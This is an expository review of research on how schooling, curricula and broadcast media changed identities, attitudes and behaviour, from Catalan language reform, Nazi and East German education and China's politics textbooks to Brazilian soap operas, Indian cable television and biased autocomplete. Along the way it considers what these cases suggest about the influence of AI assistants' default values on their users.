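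Schools can still influence which trait spreads. In one simulation, the minority cares intensely about its trait (Δ = 0.99) and supporters of the official trait care little about theirs (Δ = 0.1). The official trait settles at about 9 percent of the population if schools are neutral and reaches 20 percent if they push it at full strength. It reaches its highest share, 36 percent, when the government adjusts the pressure over time and ends at a moderate level (*s* of about 0.64).

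After France banned headscarves in state schools in 2004, the Muslim women affected were less likely to finish secondary school and identified more strongly with their religion. When Indonesia built tens of thousands of secular elementary schools in the 1970s, religious Muslims responded by opening their own schools, and people who grew up where the government had built more schools were later more attached to Islam. In Turkey, by contrast, Islamic mayors elected in 1994 helped pay for religious study groups and for dormitories where girls could wear headscarves. More girls from conservative families then went to high school, and they were less likely to marry in adolescence or to support Islamic politics later.

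### Catalan after Franco

Under the dictator Francisco Franco, who ruled Spain until 1975, schools in Catalonia taught only in Spanish, and the regime harshly punished teachers who used Catalan. Most families of Catalan origin kept speaking it at home. By the early 1980s, Catalan was the native language of about half the region's people, all of whom also spoke Spanish. Many of the rest came from families that had moved from elsewhere in Spain, and most of them spoke little or no Catalan.

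In 1983 the Catalan parliament passed a language law with one abstention and no votes against. It was meant to make every pupil fluent in Catalan and Spanish by the end of school. Catalan gradually became the main language of instruction, and schools did not separate children by the language they spoke at home.

Because the reform applied to everyone, a person's year of birth determined how many years of compulsory schooling they spent under it. People born before 1970 had none, while those born between 1977 and 1982 had eight. Clots-Figueras and Masella (2013), in *Education, language and identity*, compared these groups in a 2001 survey and found that people with more years under the reform felt more Catalan. The effect also appeared among people whose parents were not of Catalan origin, and it extended to political preferences. On a five-point scale from "only Spanish" to "only Catalan",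 each year of exposure moved respondents' answers 0.058 points toward the Catalan end, or almost half a point over eight years.

In *Compulsory language educational policies and identity formation*, Aspachs-Bracons, Clots-Figueras and colleagues compared Catalonia's compulsory language reform with a Basque reform of the same year that let parents choose the language of schooling. They found that the Catalan reform had a significant effect. Compulsion plausibly explains this, because Basque parents who disliked the new teaching could keep their children in Spanish-language classes.

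A recent reanalysis casts doubt on the Catalan result. In a single survey, everyone born in the same year is the same age, so researchers can separate the effect of schooling from that of age only by assuming how identity changes as people get older. In *Bilingual Education and Identity*, Caminal, Di Paolo and Ferrer-i-Carbonell (2025) repeated the analysis of the 2001 survey with a simpler curve for age, and the yearly effect dropped from 0.058 to −0.003. But when they kept the simpler curve, narrowed the range of birth years and adjusted for native language, the effect was 0.069. The estimate from the 2001 survey therefore depends too heavily on such choices to settle the question.

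Caminal and colleagues then used surveys of 18,081 people from 2014 to 2020, in which people born in the same year answered at different ages. The reform had almost no average effect on which language people identified with or on support for independence. It slightly reduced the share who felt "only Catalan", by 0.5 percentage points per year of exposure. At that rate, ten years of exposure, which a later reform made possible, would lower the share from 38 to 33 percent. Among native Spanish speakers the drop was 0.9 points a year, so ten years would lower the share from 15 to 6 percent. Native Catalan speakers became slightly more attached to their own language, so the two groups moved apart, as groups had in Ohio and Indiana.

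These results come from several surveys and are more stable than the earlier ones, but later politics may have hidden any effect the reform had in 2001. After Spain's Constitutional Court cut back Catalonia's new charter of self-government in 2010, support for independence rose from between 15 and 20 percent to almost half. Among people born from 1950 onward, the share who felt "only Catalan" was about 25 percent in the 2001 survey and 36 percent in the later ones. The safest conclusion is that teaching in Catalan spread the language but did not reliably spread a Catalan identity.

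### When pressure backfires

The Catalan evidence is too mixed to support a rule that adding a language changes identities and banning one causes a backlash. Some Spanish-speaking pupils seem to have moved away from the identity associated with Spanish, even though they kept the language and gained another. French schools punished children for speaking regional languages and still brought local speech closer to French.

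Rewards may explain part of the difference. French opened up jobs that villagers could not otherwise get, and Catalan became a requirement for many public jobs. German Americans already needed English and were learning it, so the ban restricted German without giving them a new reason to assimilate. It also came with public accusations of disloyalty. Spanish speakers in Catalonia faced nothing similar, since they made up about half the population and spoke the language of the Spanish state. But these cases differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show how much rewards or stigma mattered.

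The evidence on family ties is better because it comes from comparisons within each place. In Catalonia, native Spanish speakers were 62 percentage points less likely than native Catalan speakers to identify with Catalan alone, a gap much larger than any effect of the school reform. Caminal and colleagues also cite research on Prussia, where increased central spending on schools between 1886 and 1911 raised overall support for nationalist parties but strengthened Polish identity among the Polish minority. A policy can therefore appear to work on average while having the opposite effect on the group it was meant to change.

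Families can respond only to influence they notice. The German ban was a public law, and parents could see which lessons had gone. An assistant's default values are much harder to see, so a family that disagreed with them might not know there was anything to offset. In the worked example, *d* would then stay at 0.5 and P at 0.55. Later experiments have tested whether people resist an assistant's lean once they are warned about it. People who do notice can also leave more easily than a pupil in Ohio could, by switching to another assistant or using none.

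## Political teaching in schools, from Nazi Germany to China's textbook reform

A government can change what schools teach without changing the language they teach in. Twentieth-century dictatorships did this openly, with textbooks and whole subjects meant to produce loyal citizens. Democracies have done it too, for example in religion and science lessons. Historians long had to judge the results from memoirs and official claims of success. In the past two decades, economists have compared people who were taught different things at school because of when or where they grew up, using surveys taken years later.

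Most of these surveys measure attitudes rather than values, and several cannot separate school from the rest of life under a regime.

### Germans who grew up under Nazism

From 1933 to 1945, German schools taught the importance of race and the supposed inferiority of Jews in all subjects, not only biology. Young people also had to join the Hitler Youth, whose training handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for lasting effects more than 50 years after the regime fell. They used a national survey that asked seven questions about Jews in 1996 and 2006. Their sample has about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities, all with German parents and grandparents.

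Respondents answered on a seven-point scale, with 7 the most hostile. Voigtländer and Voth classed people as committed antisemites if they scored 6 or 7 on each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, are partly responsible for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims for money. About 4 percent of all respondents met this definition, compared with about 10 percent of those born in the 1930s.

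After adjustment for education and other characteristics, people born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely than everyone else to be committed antisemites. Older Germans are generally more hostile to Jews, so a fairer comparison is with other people born before 1950, which gives a gap of 3.9 percentage points. On the average of all seven questions, the 1930s group was roughly 0.3 standard deviations more hostile than everyone else and 0.2 more than others born before 1950.

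People born in the 1920s were also more hostile on average. The share of committed antisemites was higher than normal among women born in that decade, but not among men. Voigtländer and Voth attribute the absence of a rise among men to the war. Many young fanatics volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had particularly high casualties, and fewer men of this generation survived in places with more antisemitic activity.

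The role of schools is less certain. Every German school taught Nazi ideology, so Voigtländer and Voth could not compare children who had these lessons with children who did not. Instead, they argue by elimination that schools and youth organizations are the most likely causes. The numbers of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi Party members per person varied between towns, but none predicted the extra antisemitism of people who grew up under the regime. However, a child born in 1939 was only six when the war ended and had barely started school, so some of the effect may have come from homes and neighbors.

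### Where prejudice already existed

A Nazi upbringing had a larger effect in some towns than in others. Between 1890 and 1912, parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish program competed in national elections and won more than 40 percent of the vote in some districts. Voigtländer and Voth used their average vote share as a measure of older prejudice. They estimate that being born in the 1930s raised a person's chance of being a committed antisemite by

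4.3 + 0.40*v*

percentage points, where *v* is the percentage of the vote that these parties had won locally. The increase was therefore 4.3 points in a town where they had won nothing and 8.3 points in a town where they had won 10 percent. Indoctrination also worked in places without a tradition of antisemitic voting, but only about half as well as in the second town.

Voigtländer and Voth suggest that confirmation bias explains the difference, because people more readily accept information that fits what they already believe. But young children have few political beliefs to confirm, so their families probably mattered more. Where prejudice was common, parents and teachers both taught it, and children who didn't learn it at home learned it at school. Elsewhere, more parents may have taught the opposite. Alfons Heck, who rose high in the Hitler Youth, later wrote that children like him had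 no chance "unless our parents were brave enough to resist the tide".

The effect also outlasted the generation that the Nazis taught. In towns where an unusually large share of people born in the 1930s were committed antisemites, people born after 1945, and even after 1975, were more antisemitic than the old election results would predict. These younger people presumably learned their attitudes from their families and communities.

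### Forty-five years of communism

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, used Germany's division after the war to study whether a political system changes what people want from government. East Germans lived under a communist government until 1990, while West Germans lived in a market economy. Average incomes on the two sides had been almost identical before the war, and the border reflected the positions of the occupying armies and bargaining among the Allies, not a difference of opinion among Germans.

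"Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)" analyzed German surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. It counted respondents as favoring state provision if they answered "only the state" or "mostly the state". East Germans favored state provision more than West Germans did, although decades of intrusive government might have turned them against it. In 1997 the gap was between 15 and 18 percentage points on each question, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. It was largest among older people, who had lived under communism the longest.

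Some East Germans had a material reason to favor state provision, because the East was poorer and gained from it. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* (2006), a summary of an earlier version of the study, attributes about a third of the gap to this. East Germans were also more likely to believe, as communism had taught, that social conditions determine how people fare in life.

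The gap narrowed between 1997 and 2002. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would almost disappear in 20 to 40 years if it kept narrowing at the same pace. They attributed about one third of the narrowing to younger generations replacing older ones and two thirds to individuals changing their views.

The gap closed more slowly after 2002. When the same panel answered the questions again in 2017, it had narrowed significantly since 2002 on only one of the five, support for the unemployed. Among people who answered in all three years, it had not narrowed significantly on any question after 2002. At the pace of those 15 years, the gap on support for the sick would take almost another century to close. Among Germans born in the 1990s, those with at least one parent from the East favored state support more on two of the five questions. Being born in the East made no measurable difference.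 As with antisemitism, families seem to have passed on attitudes that schools no longer taught.

Migration complicates the comparison because about three million people left East Germany before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and those who disliked state control may have been more likely to go. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that a gap caused only by migration would not shrink as the same individuals got used to a new system. Their argument is good for the part of the gap that closed by 2002 but weaker for the part that remained.

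The study also measures the effect of East German society as a whole. East Germans had socialist lessons, but they also had state television, state employers and a state that provided most services. Their preferences might have been much the same without the lessons.

### One year less of socialist school

In *Long-Lasting Effects of Socialist Education*, Fuchs-Schündeln and Masella (2016) isolated the effect of schooling by comparing East Germans born from 1971 to 1977 who were almost the same age but had spent different amounts of time in socialist education. Children who turned six by May 31 started school that September, while those who turned six a day later had to wait another year. The older child had therefore spent one more year in socialist education when the school system changed after the fall of the Berlin Wall. To remove the effect of starting school at an older age, Fuchs-Schündeln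 and Masella subtracted the equivalent difference among West Germans.

An extra year of socialist education reduced the chance of getting a college degree. Among men born from 1974 to 1977, it also reduced working hours and the chance of having a job in their thirties. Women's employment did not change. Two subjects about socialism took up almost 14 percent of teaching time in grades 7 to 10, and teachers in all subjects discouraged independent thinking. Fuchs-Schündeln and Masella believe that this combination weakened pupils' initiative. But they measured education and work, so their results do not show whether an extra year made anyone more socialist.

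East German schools also rewarded political compliance. Only a minority of pupils could attend the high schools that led to university. Admission depended partly on grades and partly on a statement about the pupil's personality, which the school director wrote with help from the official youth organization. The statement covered how far the pupil's words and actions showed identification with the state. Ambitious pupils therefore had good reason to express loyalty whatever they believed. Between 1994 and 2011, reunified Germany compensated 67,400 people whose education or careers the East German authorities had blocked for political reasons.

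### China's new politics textbooks

In 2001 China's education ministry announced a school curriculum reform meant to give students "a correct worldview, a correct view on life, and a correct value system". The reform included new politics textbooks for senior high schools, which all provinces except Shanghai adopted between 2004 and 2010. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used this reform to measure the effect of curriculum content alone.

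The researchers first compared the old and new textbooks. The word "election" appears twice in the old ones and 120 times in the new ones. Mentions of "democracy" rise from 11 to 282, while mentions of the "market economy" fall from 208 to 67. The new textbooks describe democracy as orderly participation under the leadership of the Communist Party and teach that markets on their own cause waste, instability and inequality. They also promote the rule of law, a national identity that includes ethnic minorities, and concern for the environment.

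Each province introduced the textbooks only for pupils who were just entering high school. Those already there kept the old ones and took exams based on them, so pupils one year apart in the same province studied different material. Richer provinces tended to adopt the reform earlier, which means that a simple comparison between provinces would be misleading. Cantoni and colleagues instead estimated the equation

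answer = province + entry year + β × new textbooks + error

As in Fouka's comparison of four American states, this method removes lasting regional differences and nationwide changes, leaving β as the estimated effect of the new textbooks. Suppose average trust in officials, on a five-point scale, is 3.30 among the last pupils to use the old textbooks in one province and 3.60 among the first to use the new ones. In another province, where pupils in both years used the old textbooks, it rises from 3.40 to 3.45. The estimated effect is then 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 points.

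In the spring of 2013, Cantoni and colleagues emailed a survey to all undergraduates at Peking University, one of China's most selective universities. The 1,954 students who responded came from 29 provinces and had left high school roughly one to four years earlier. Of these, 1,335 had studied the new curriculum. About 94 percent of respondents correctly identified the cover of the textbook their province would have used.

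The table below gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers are changes in the direction the government wanted.

| Attitude | Effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government officials | 0.25 | Yes |
| Belief that China is democratic | 0.21 | Yes |
| Skepticism about free markets | 0.19 | Yes |
| Belief that officials are honest and public-spirited | 0.16 | Yes |
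| Doubt about ordinary people's political judgment | 0.16 | Borderline |
| Identifying as Chinese rather than as a world citizen | 0.07 | No |
| Inclusive views of ethnic minorities | 0.06 | No |
| Support for protecting the environment | −0.16 | No |

If trust follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.25 standard deviations moves an average student from the 50th percentile of the original distribution to about the 60th. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.42. In an earlier version of the results, which the researchers summarized for the economics site VoxEU, the new textbooks moved beliefs about Chinese democracy by about 0.25 standard deviations, while students whose parents belonged to the Communist Party differed from other students by only 0.10.

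The persuasion rate is another measure of the effect's size. It is the share of people who adopt a view because of the teaching, out of all those who would not otherwise have held it. The new textbooks raised by 8.7 percentage points the share of students who did not think a market economy was always preferable. Without the new textbooks, about 36 percent would have thought it always was, so the persuasion rate is 8.7 ÷ 36, or about 24 percent. The median rate across all the questions was 8 percent. The earlier summary gave a figure of around 20 percent, so the effect looks smaller in the published article.

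The effect on trust is also more robust than some of the others. When Cantoni and colleagues allowed each province to have its own trend over time, it was still 0.22. But the effect on belief in Chinese democracy fell to 0.12 and was no longer statistically significant, while the effect on national identity rose to 0.24 and became significant.

The new textbooks may have failed to shift students' views on the environment because they use the term "environmental protection" only four times, and students may have thought that it conflicted with economic growth. Limited coverage does not explain the weak results on identity, since mentions of the term for the Chinese nation as a whole rose from one to 100. Students may have had firmer views about who they were than about the honesty of local officials, with whom few of them could have had much experience.

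Part of the effect may have come from new information. Students who used the new textbooks were 8 percentage points more likely to know that villagers elect their village heads. Learning about these elections could reasonably make someone rate China as more democratic, even if the textbook's praise of the system didn't persuade them.

### What the exams did

The *gaokao*, China's national college entrance exam, largely determines which university and subject a student can enter. Officials revised its syllabus to match the new textbooks, and Cantoni and colleagues found a matching syllabus change for every textbook change they studied. Pupils therefore had a strong reason to learn the new material even if they doubted it.

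The reform was also supposed to replace memorization with discussion, but this failed because teachers and pupils still had to prepare for the exam. Students who had used the new curriculum reported no significant difference in teaching methods. This makes the study easier to interpret, since the content of lessons changed without a significant change in how they were taught.

All pupils studied the politics textbooks in tenth grade. Pupils on the humanities track were tested on the material again in the *gaokao*, while those on the science track took a less important test on it in eleventh grade. The new textbooks raised trust in officials by 0.45 standard deviations on the humanities track and 0.30 on the science track. Belief that China is democratic rose by 0.51 and 0.21 standard deviations, respectively. Skepticism about markets rose by 21 percentage points on the humanities track and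 by a statistically insignificant 4 points on the science track. These groups are small and the gaps between them could be due to chance, but the pattern suggests that a high-stakes exam strengthens the effect but isn't necessary for it.

Exams make people pay attention to material they did not choose. AI assistants usually lack this advantage, unless a school uses an AI tutor to teach a curriculum that students are tested on.

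### Sincere beliefs and safe answers

A student who reports trusting the police may mean it, or may be giving an answer that seems correct or unlikely to cause trouble. A new curriculum could change students' answers without changing their beliefs, either because they repeat what earned marks in an exam or because they learn which opinions they should express. Cantoni and colleagues tested both possibilities.

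The researchers took most of their questions from existing social surveys and asked for opinions in a format no exam had used. If students had still been looking for a correct answer, their responses should have clustered around it. On trust in local government, the most common answer was 3 out of 5 under both curricula, but the share of students choosing it fell from 48 percent under the old curriculum to 45 percent under the new one. The share answering 4 rose by almost 12 percentage points, which is hard to explain if students were copying the most common answer.

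Students seem to have answered honestly even about those in power, where fear should have been strongest. Sixty-five percent rated their trust in local government at 3 or below, and 47 percent did so for the police. They answered privately online after being promised confidentiality, and no question concerned banned topics such as multiparty elections. Peking University also has a reputation for open criticism of the government. The reform's effects were no larger among more risk-averse students, who should have been the most careful about what they revealed.

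The new textbooks also had almost no effect on trust in banks, foreign investors, nongovernmental organizations or people in general, so students had not simply become more trusting or agreeable. The results also suggest that students were not just repeating their textbooks, because they did not become more supportive of environmental protection, which the textbooks promoted.

These tests make it unlikely that students were just repeating exam answers. They are less conclusive about self-censorship, because students may not have believed the promise of confidentiality. Cantoni and colleagues add that a state's power to shape which opinions seem acceptable could itself matter, because it affects public debate. That power was much more direct in East Germany, where people had to show loyalty to advance.

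The survey has other weaknesses. Only 18.6 percent of undergraduates responded. A paper follow-up survey the next year reached 347 students who had not taken part, and its estimates had the same sign as the original ones on 8 of 12 measures, though all were imprecise. Peking University students may also differ from other students in ways that could push the results in opposite directions. They had been exceptionally good at learning from textbooks, but many were more liberal and more critical of the state.

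### From attitudes to behavior

Students could easily give safe answers whatever they believed, so evidence on behavior would be more convincing. Students who had used the new textbooks were less likely to have invested in stocks or bonds, by 0.21 standard deviations, which fits their greater skepticism about markets. But only about a tenth of the whole sample had ever bought stocks, and this evidence was also self-reported.

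The textbooks had no significant effect on whether students had voted or planned to vote in local elections, joined the Communist Party, taken part in other political groups or worked with members of ethnic minorities. Students had few opportunities for political activity. Beijing, for example, had last held local elections in 2011, before the youngest students arrived.

Cantoni and colleagues therefore turned to a survey of the wider Chinese population. Educated adults whose trust in local officials was one standard deviation higher were 2 percentage points less likely to have recently attended a demonstration. The new textbooks raised this kind of trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would imply a drop of 0.5 points, or roughly one sixth of the approximately 3 percent of people who had attended a demonstration. This calculation assumes that trust reduces protest, but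 people may also lose trust because they protested.

### Religion and evolution in democracies

Democratic governments also decide what children must learn, and people there have less reason to hide their opinions. Between 1972 and 2004, several West German states ended compulsory religious education and let pupils take ethics classes instead. In *Can Schools Change Religious Attitudes?*, Arold, Woessmann and Zierow (2022) compared people from different states who went to school before and after the change. Those who had the choice were less religious as adults. They prayed and went to church less, and fewer were church members. They also held more egalitarian views of gender roles, were less likely to marry and had fewer children.

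Their ethical and political values did not change, perhaps because the ethics classes covered similar moral ground. Religiosity is close to what Schwartz calls tradition, so the effect on it is some of the best evidence that schools can change something deeper than an opinion on one issue. It also shows that compulsion matters, because religious families could still choose religious lessons, so the effect must have come mainly from pupils who would not have chosen them.

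American states have repeatedly revised their science standards, some adding material on evolution and others removing it. Arold (2024), in *Evolution versus Creationism in the Classroom*, found that pupils whose states covered evolution more fully knew more about it at school. They were also more likely to accept it as adults and to work in the life sciences. The fuller coverage did not make them less religious or change their political attitudes, although both are often linked to beliefs about evolution.

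### Speed, persistence and failures

In China, the first pupils to use the new textbooks had different political views from those one year ahead of them. A curriculum can therefore change the pupils who study it within a few years, although it takes decades to change the population as they replace older generations. The lasting effects in Germany came from much more than textbooks, and families helped to sustain them.

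| Teaching | Length of exposure | How long the effect lasted | Where it failed or faded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi schools and youth groups | Up to 12 years | Visible after 51 and 61 years, with traces in later generations | Weaker in towns without a history of antisemitic voting |
| East German communism as a whole | Up to 45 years | Visible 27 years after reunification | Narrowed between 1997 and 2002, then mostly stalled |
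| An extra year of East German schooling | 1 year | Visible in education and men's work after age 30 | No effect on women's employment; attitudes not measured |
| China's politics textbooks | One high school course | Visible 1 to 4 years after high school; later effects unknown | Environment, views of minorities, political participation |
| End of compulsory religious education in West German states | Varied with age at the reform | Visible in adulthood | No change in ethical or political values |
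| Fuller teaching of evolution in American states | Part of science lessons | Visible in adulthood | No change in religiosity or political attitudes |

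## Radio and television: influence without compulsion

Broadcasting is a closer precedent for AI assistants than schooling is, in two respects. People choose whether to watch television, whereas pupils have to attend school, so a commercial broadcaster has to attract its audience. It also usually cares more about keeping viewers than about what they come to believe.

La Ferrara (2015), in *Mass Media and Social Change*, distinguishes three ways entertainment can affect people. It can give them information, offer role models that may change their preferences, and take up time they would have spent on something else. It may also change perceived norms, meaning people's beliefs about what others do or approve of.

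### Small families on Brazilian television

Between 1960 and 2000, the fertility rate in Brazil fell from 6.3 to 2.3 children per woman. The government had no policy of limiting births, and for a time even advertising contraceptives was illegal. Television spread during the same decades, from 8 percent of households in 1970 to 81 percent in 1991. The most popular programs were soap operas called *novelas*, and one network, Rede Globo, produced almost all of them. A typical novela drew 60 to 80 million viewers.

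*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) examined 115 novelas that Globo showed between 1965 and 1999. Of the main female characters aged 50 or younger, 72 percent had no children and 21 percent had one. The novelas did not explicitly promote family planning. Some of their writers opposed the military government and used their plots to spread ideas such as women's emancipation. The families were also small because a plot usually followed four or five of them, and large ones would have meant too many characters. The government had backed Globo to unite the country and was more interested in populating remote border regions than in reducing births.

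Globo's signal reached only 4 of 3,659 local areas in 1970, but 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. La Ferrara and colleagues compared births in each area before and after the signal arrived, allowing for the national decline in fertility. Comparing each area with itself matters because Globo reached the most developed areas first, where families were already smaller. Fertility showed an extra decline only after Globo arrived.

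The version published in 2012 found that Globo coverage lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, according to Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012). That is 5 percent of the average chance, and about the same as the effect of 1.6 more years of schooling. Over 30 years of a woman's life, this would add up to 0.15 fewer children. Globo's arrival accounts for about 7 percent of the overall decline in fertility.

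In the 2008 version, coverage had no clear effect on women under 25. It reduced births by 8 percent among women aged 25 to 34 and 11 percent among those aged 35 to 44. This pattern suggests that women stopped having children earlier rather than starting later. The effect was larger in poorer and less educated households, which had fewer other ways to learn about small families.

Several findings suggest that viewers imitated the characters. Where Globo was available, there was a 33 percent chance that an area's 20 most popular baby names included the name of a main character from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5 percent elsewhere. The effect on births was stronger among women close in age to that year's heroines, and just after novelas in which characters moved up in society. A rival network, SBT, had no significant effect on births. It relied on shows from Mexico and the United States,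 which Brazilians generally did not see as realistic portrayals of their lives.

The census recorded births but not attitudes, so the study cannot show whether women came to value large families less or saw that a smaller family was possible. It also cannot show whether the effect would have lasted without the broadcasts, because Globo stayed on the air.

### Cable television in Indian villages

The economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster (2009) studied attitudes more directly, using a survey that followed 2,700 households in 180 Indian villages from 2001 to 2003. Cable television arrived in 21 of the villages during that time, 91 already had it and 68 never got it. Jensen and Oster tracked how each woman's answers changed when cable came to her village. They found that in the year cable arrived, women became less tolerant of husbands beating their wives, less likely to prefer a son and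 less likely to be pregnant, and gained more say in household decisions.

In *All You Need is Cable TV?*, Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018) reanalyzed the data and reproduced most of these results. They also estimated the effect separately for each of the six situations in which respondents judged whether a beating was acceptable.

| Reason for the beating | Change in share of women who accept it (percentage points) | Statistically significant? |
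|---|---|---|
| She cooks badly | −7.1 | Yes |
| She misuses household money | −5.4 | Yes |
| She neglects the children | −3.6 | Yes |
| She shows disrespect | −2.8 | No |
| He suspects her of being unfaithful | +1.3 | No |
| She leaves home without telling him | +1.6 | No |

Overall, women accepted beating in an average of 0.16 fewer situations, or about one fewer for every six women. But the share who rejected it in all six situations did not change, so cable seems to have changed opinions about particular excuses without producing a general rejection of violence.

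Iversen and Palmer-Jones raised other problems. Jensen and Oster had described the question about money as one about a wife whose family did not provide the expected jewelry. Without that question, the overall effect shrinks by a third and is only borderline significant. The effect was also close to zero among women with no schooling, who made up 54 percent of the sample. These women watched less television, but that cannot fully explain the result, because in villages with cable, 83 percent of those with a set at home watched every week. Only 21 villages changed cable status, so the study had little power to detect modest effects, which makes a significant result more likely to be a fluke.

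In the World Bank's *How scientific are scientific replications?*, the economist Berk Özler criticized an earlier version of the reanalysis for data mining, because it dropped the question with the largest effect and ran 54 subgroup tests without correcting for their number. Jensen and Oster replied that they remained confident in the result on beating, since only one of 18 ways of building the index made it insignificant. Özler's criticism is fair for the finer subgroups, but the misdescribed question and the small number of villages are problems regardless of how many tests the critics ran.

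The result on women's autonomy holds up better. After cable arrived, women were 8 percentage points more likely to have a say in major household purchases, and the overall autonomy index stayed significant when Iversen and Palmer-Jones removed either of two overlapping questions. Still, the change was fast enough to warrant caution, because something else may have reached these villages at about the same time as cable. The survey did not record which programs women watched, so it is unclear whether they were imitating characters, as Brazilian viewers seem to have done.

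### What other people approve of

In 1994 Rwandan radio helped incite a genocide that killed about three quarters of the country's Tutsi minority. Ten years later the nongovernmental organization LaBenevolencija launched *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), a radio soap opera meant to promote reconciliation. It follows two fictional communities in conflict, and a boy and girl from opposite sides who fall in love and start a youth movement for peace.

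In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Paluck (2009) tested *Musekeweya* in a randomized experiment with 480 adults, 40 from each of 12 communities. She matched the communities in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to hear the program, while the other heard a soap opera about health. Once a month for a year, research assistants played four 20-minute episodes to each group. People gathered as they usually did to listen to the radio, and nobody guided their discussion.

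At the end of the year, the *Musekeweya* listeners were no more likely than the others to hold the beliefs that the program taught, such as that violence builds up gradually or that bystanders share responsibility for it. They were slightly less likely to believe that traumatized people can recover. But their answers about how people should behave had changed. For a person with a 50 percent chance of advising their children to marry within their own group, hearing the program would have lowered that chance to about 40 percent. Listeners were also more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree.

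Paluck's questions did not fully separate beliefs from norms. She counted "I advise my children" to marry within the group as a question about norms, although a parent's advice presumably also reflects the parent's own opinion. The evidence on behavior is more convincing. At a farewell party, the researchers gave each community a portable stereo and cassettes and discreetly recorded how people decided to share them. Someone usually proposed handing the stereo to the local authority. At least one person objected or offered an alternative in five of the six *Musekeweya* groups, but in only one of the six health groups.

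Paluck suggests that listening together was important because people could see their neighbors react to the program. A listener who privately disliked keeping quiet could find out that others felt the same. The experiment did not include people who listened alone, so this explanation remains untested. It also did not follow listeners after the year ended. *Musekeweya* resembled commercial television less than the other cases did, because its makers wanted to change people and the researchers brought it to the audience.

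### Entertainment and voting in Italy

Silvio Berlusconi's private television network, Mediaset, reached some parts of Italy earlier than others in the early 1980s, when it showed only entertainment. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) used these differences in timing to study the network's effect on later voting. People with early access to Mediaset were more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party in 1994, the first time it ran. The effect lasted for five elections, up to 2008, about a quarter of a century after the early broadcasts.

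The shows aired before the party existed, so they could not have promoted it. Durante and colleagues found that people who had watched as children were less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded as adults, and argue that this made them more receptive to populist rhetoric. A plausible reason is that children watching light entertainment spent less time reading or talking with adults. But the effect on voting came from the heaviest viewers, who included the elderly as well as the very young, and childhood development cannot explain why older viewers changed their votes. They may have grown attached to the channels or their owner.

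The best evidence that broadcasting can have a lasting effect comes from Mediaset, because people who received it early still voted differently many years later. Civic-mindedness is closer to a value than a vote is, so a decline in it would be more serious than the change in voting.

### How assistants differ from broadcasting

Like television, assistants are something people choose to use, and they come mostly from a few companies that compete for users. The Brazilian case shows that such a product can change behavior without anyone planning it. The families on Globo's shows were small partly because this was convenient for scriptwriters, and an assistant's default values may also include priorities that its makers never chose. But wide reach alone is not enough to change behavior, since SBT was also a national network and had no measurable effect on births.

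Americans watch television for more than four hours a day on average, according to de Kleer's *How Entertainment Media Shapes Electoral Behavior*. An AI assistant may instead save its user time, for example by drafting a letter in seconds. It could still displace other influences if people ask it questions they would once have taken to a parent, a colleague or a priest.

The largest difference between broadcasting and AI assistants is privacy. Brazilian viewers knew that much of the country had seen the same episode, and Rwandan listeners could hear their neighbors cheer. People usually ask an assistant for advice alone and do not know what it has told anyone else. Even if it gave millions of people the same advice, they would not necessarily learn that others accepted it. Assistants are therefore probably worse than broadcasting at changing perceived norms, unless people start to treat an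 assistant's answers as a guide to what most others think.

An assistant can also discuss a user's own marriage or job and answer objections, whereas a novela heroine could influence only viewers who saw something of themselves in her. This could make an assistant more persuasive than a soap opera. But users steer the conversation, and an assistant that follows their lead may strengthen the views they already have.

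Because each user gets different answers, an assistant can have a large effect on individuals without shifting the population's average. If it moved half of its users 0.2 standard deviations toward tradition and the other half 0.2 away from it, the average would stay the same. If a default value shared by all the conversations then added 0.05 in one direction, the average would shift by only 0.05. Researchers who measured only the average would miss most of the change.

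Studies of AI assistants could also miss effects on people who don't use them. In India, some of the changes in attitudes appeared among women whose homes had no television. Some had watched at a neighbor's house, and others may have picked up new ideas in conversation. If assistant users also pass on what they absorb, comparing users with nonusers in one town will understate the total effect. Jensen and Oster compared whole villages, which avoids most of this problem but requires a technology to reach different places at different times.

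## Biased writing suggestions and their users' opinions, 2018 to 2026

Autocomplete suggests the next few words as a person types, and the suggestions they accept become part of their own text. If the suggestions are biased in one direction, the text may be too, and the writer may come to agree with it. Researchers have tested both effects since 2018, first with simple touchscreen keyboards and later with large language models.

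### Restaurant reviews and photo captions

In *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018) asked 38 people to review four restaurants each, two they had found better than average and two worse. The participants typed on a keyboard that offered three phrases at a time. It favored phrases typical of five-star reviews for half of the reviews and phrases typical of one-star reviews for the other half. Raters scored the positive content of each sentence from 0 to 2. The average was 1.22 with the positive phrases and 0.98 with the negative ones. This difference was about three quarters of the difference between reviews whose ratings were one star apart.

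Participants also gave each restaurant a star rating before and after writing. Ratings rose by 0.27 stars with the positive phrases and by 0.1 with the negative ones, a difference that could easily be chance in so small a group. Although the phrases changed what people wrote, there was no clear sign that they changed their opinions of the restaurants.

A keyboard's suggestions can become biased by accident. Arnold and colleagues trained their keyboard on equal numbers of reviews with each star rating. Even before they skewed it, raters judged its phrases more positive than the reviewers' own words in 164 of 263 comparisons at the start of a sentence. Participants also made more favorable comments about the positive phrases, so a company that gave users what they liked might strengthen the positive bias without meaning to.

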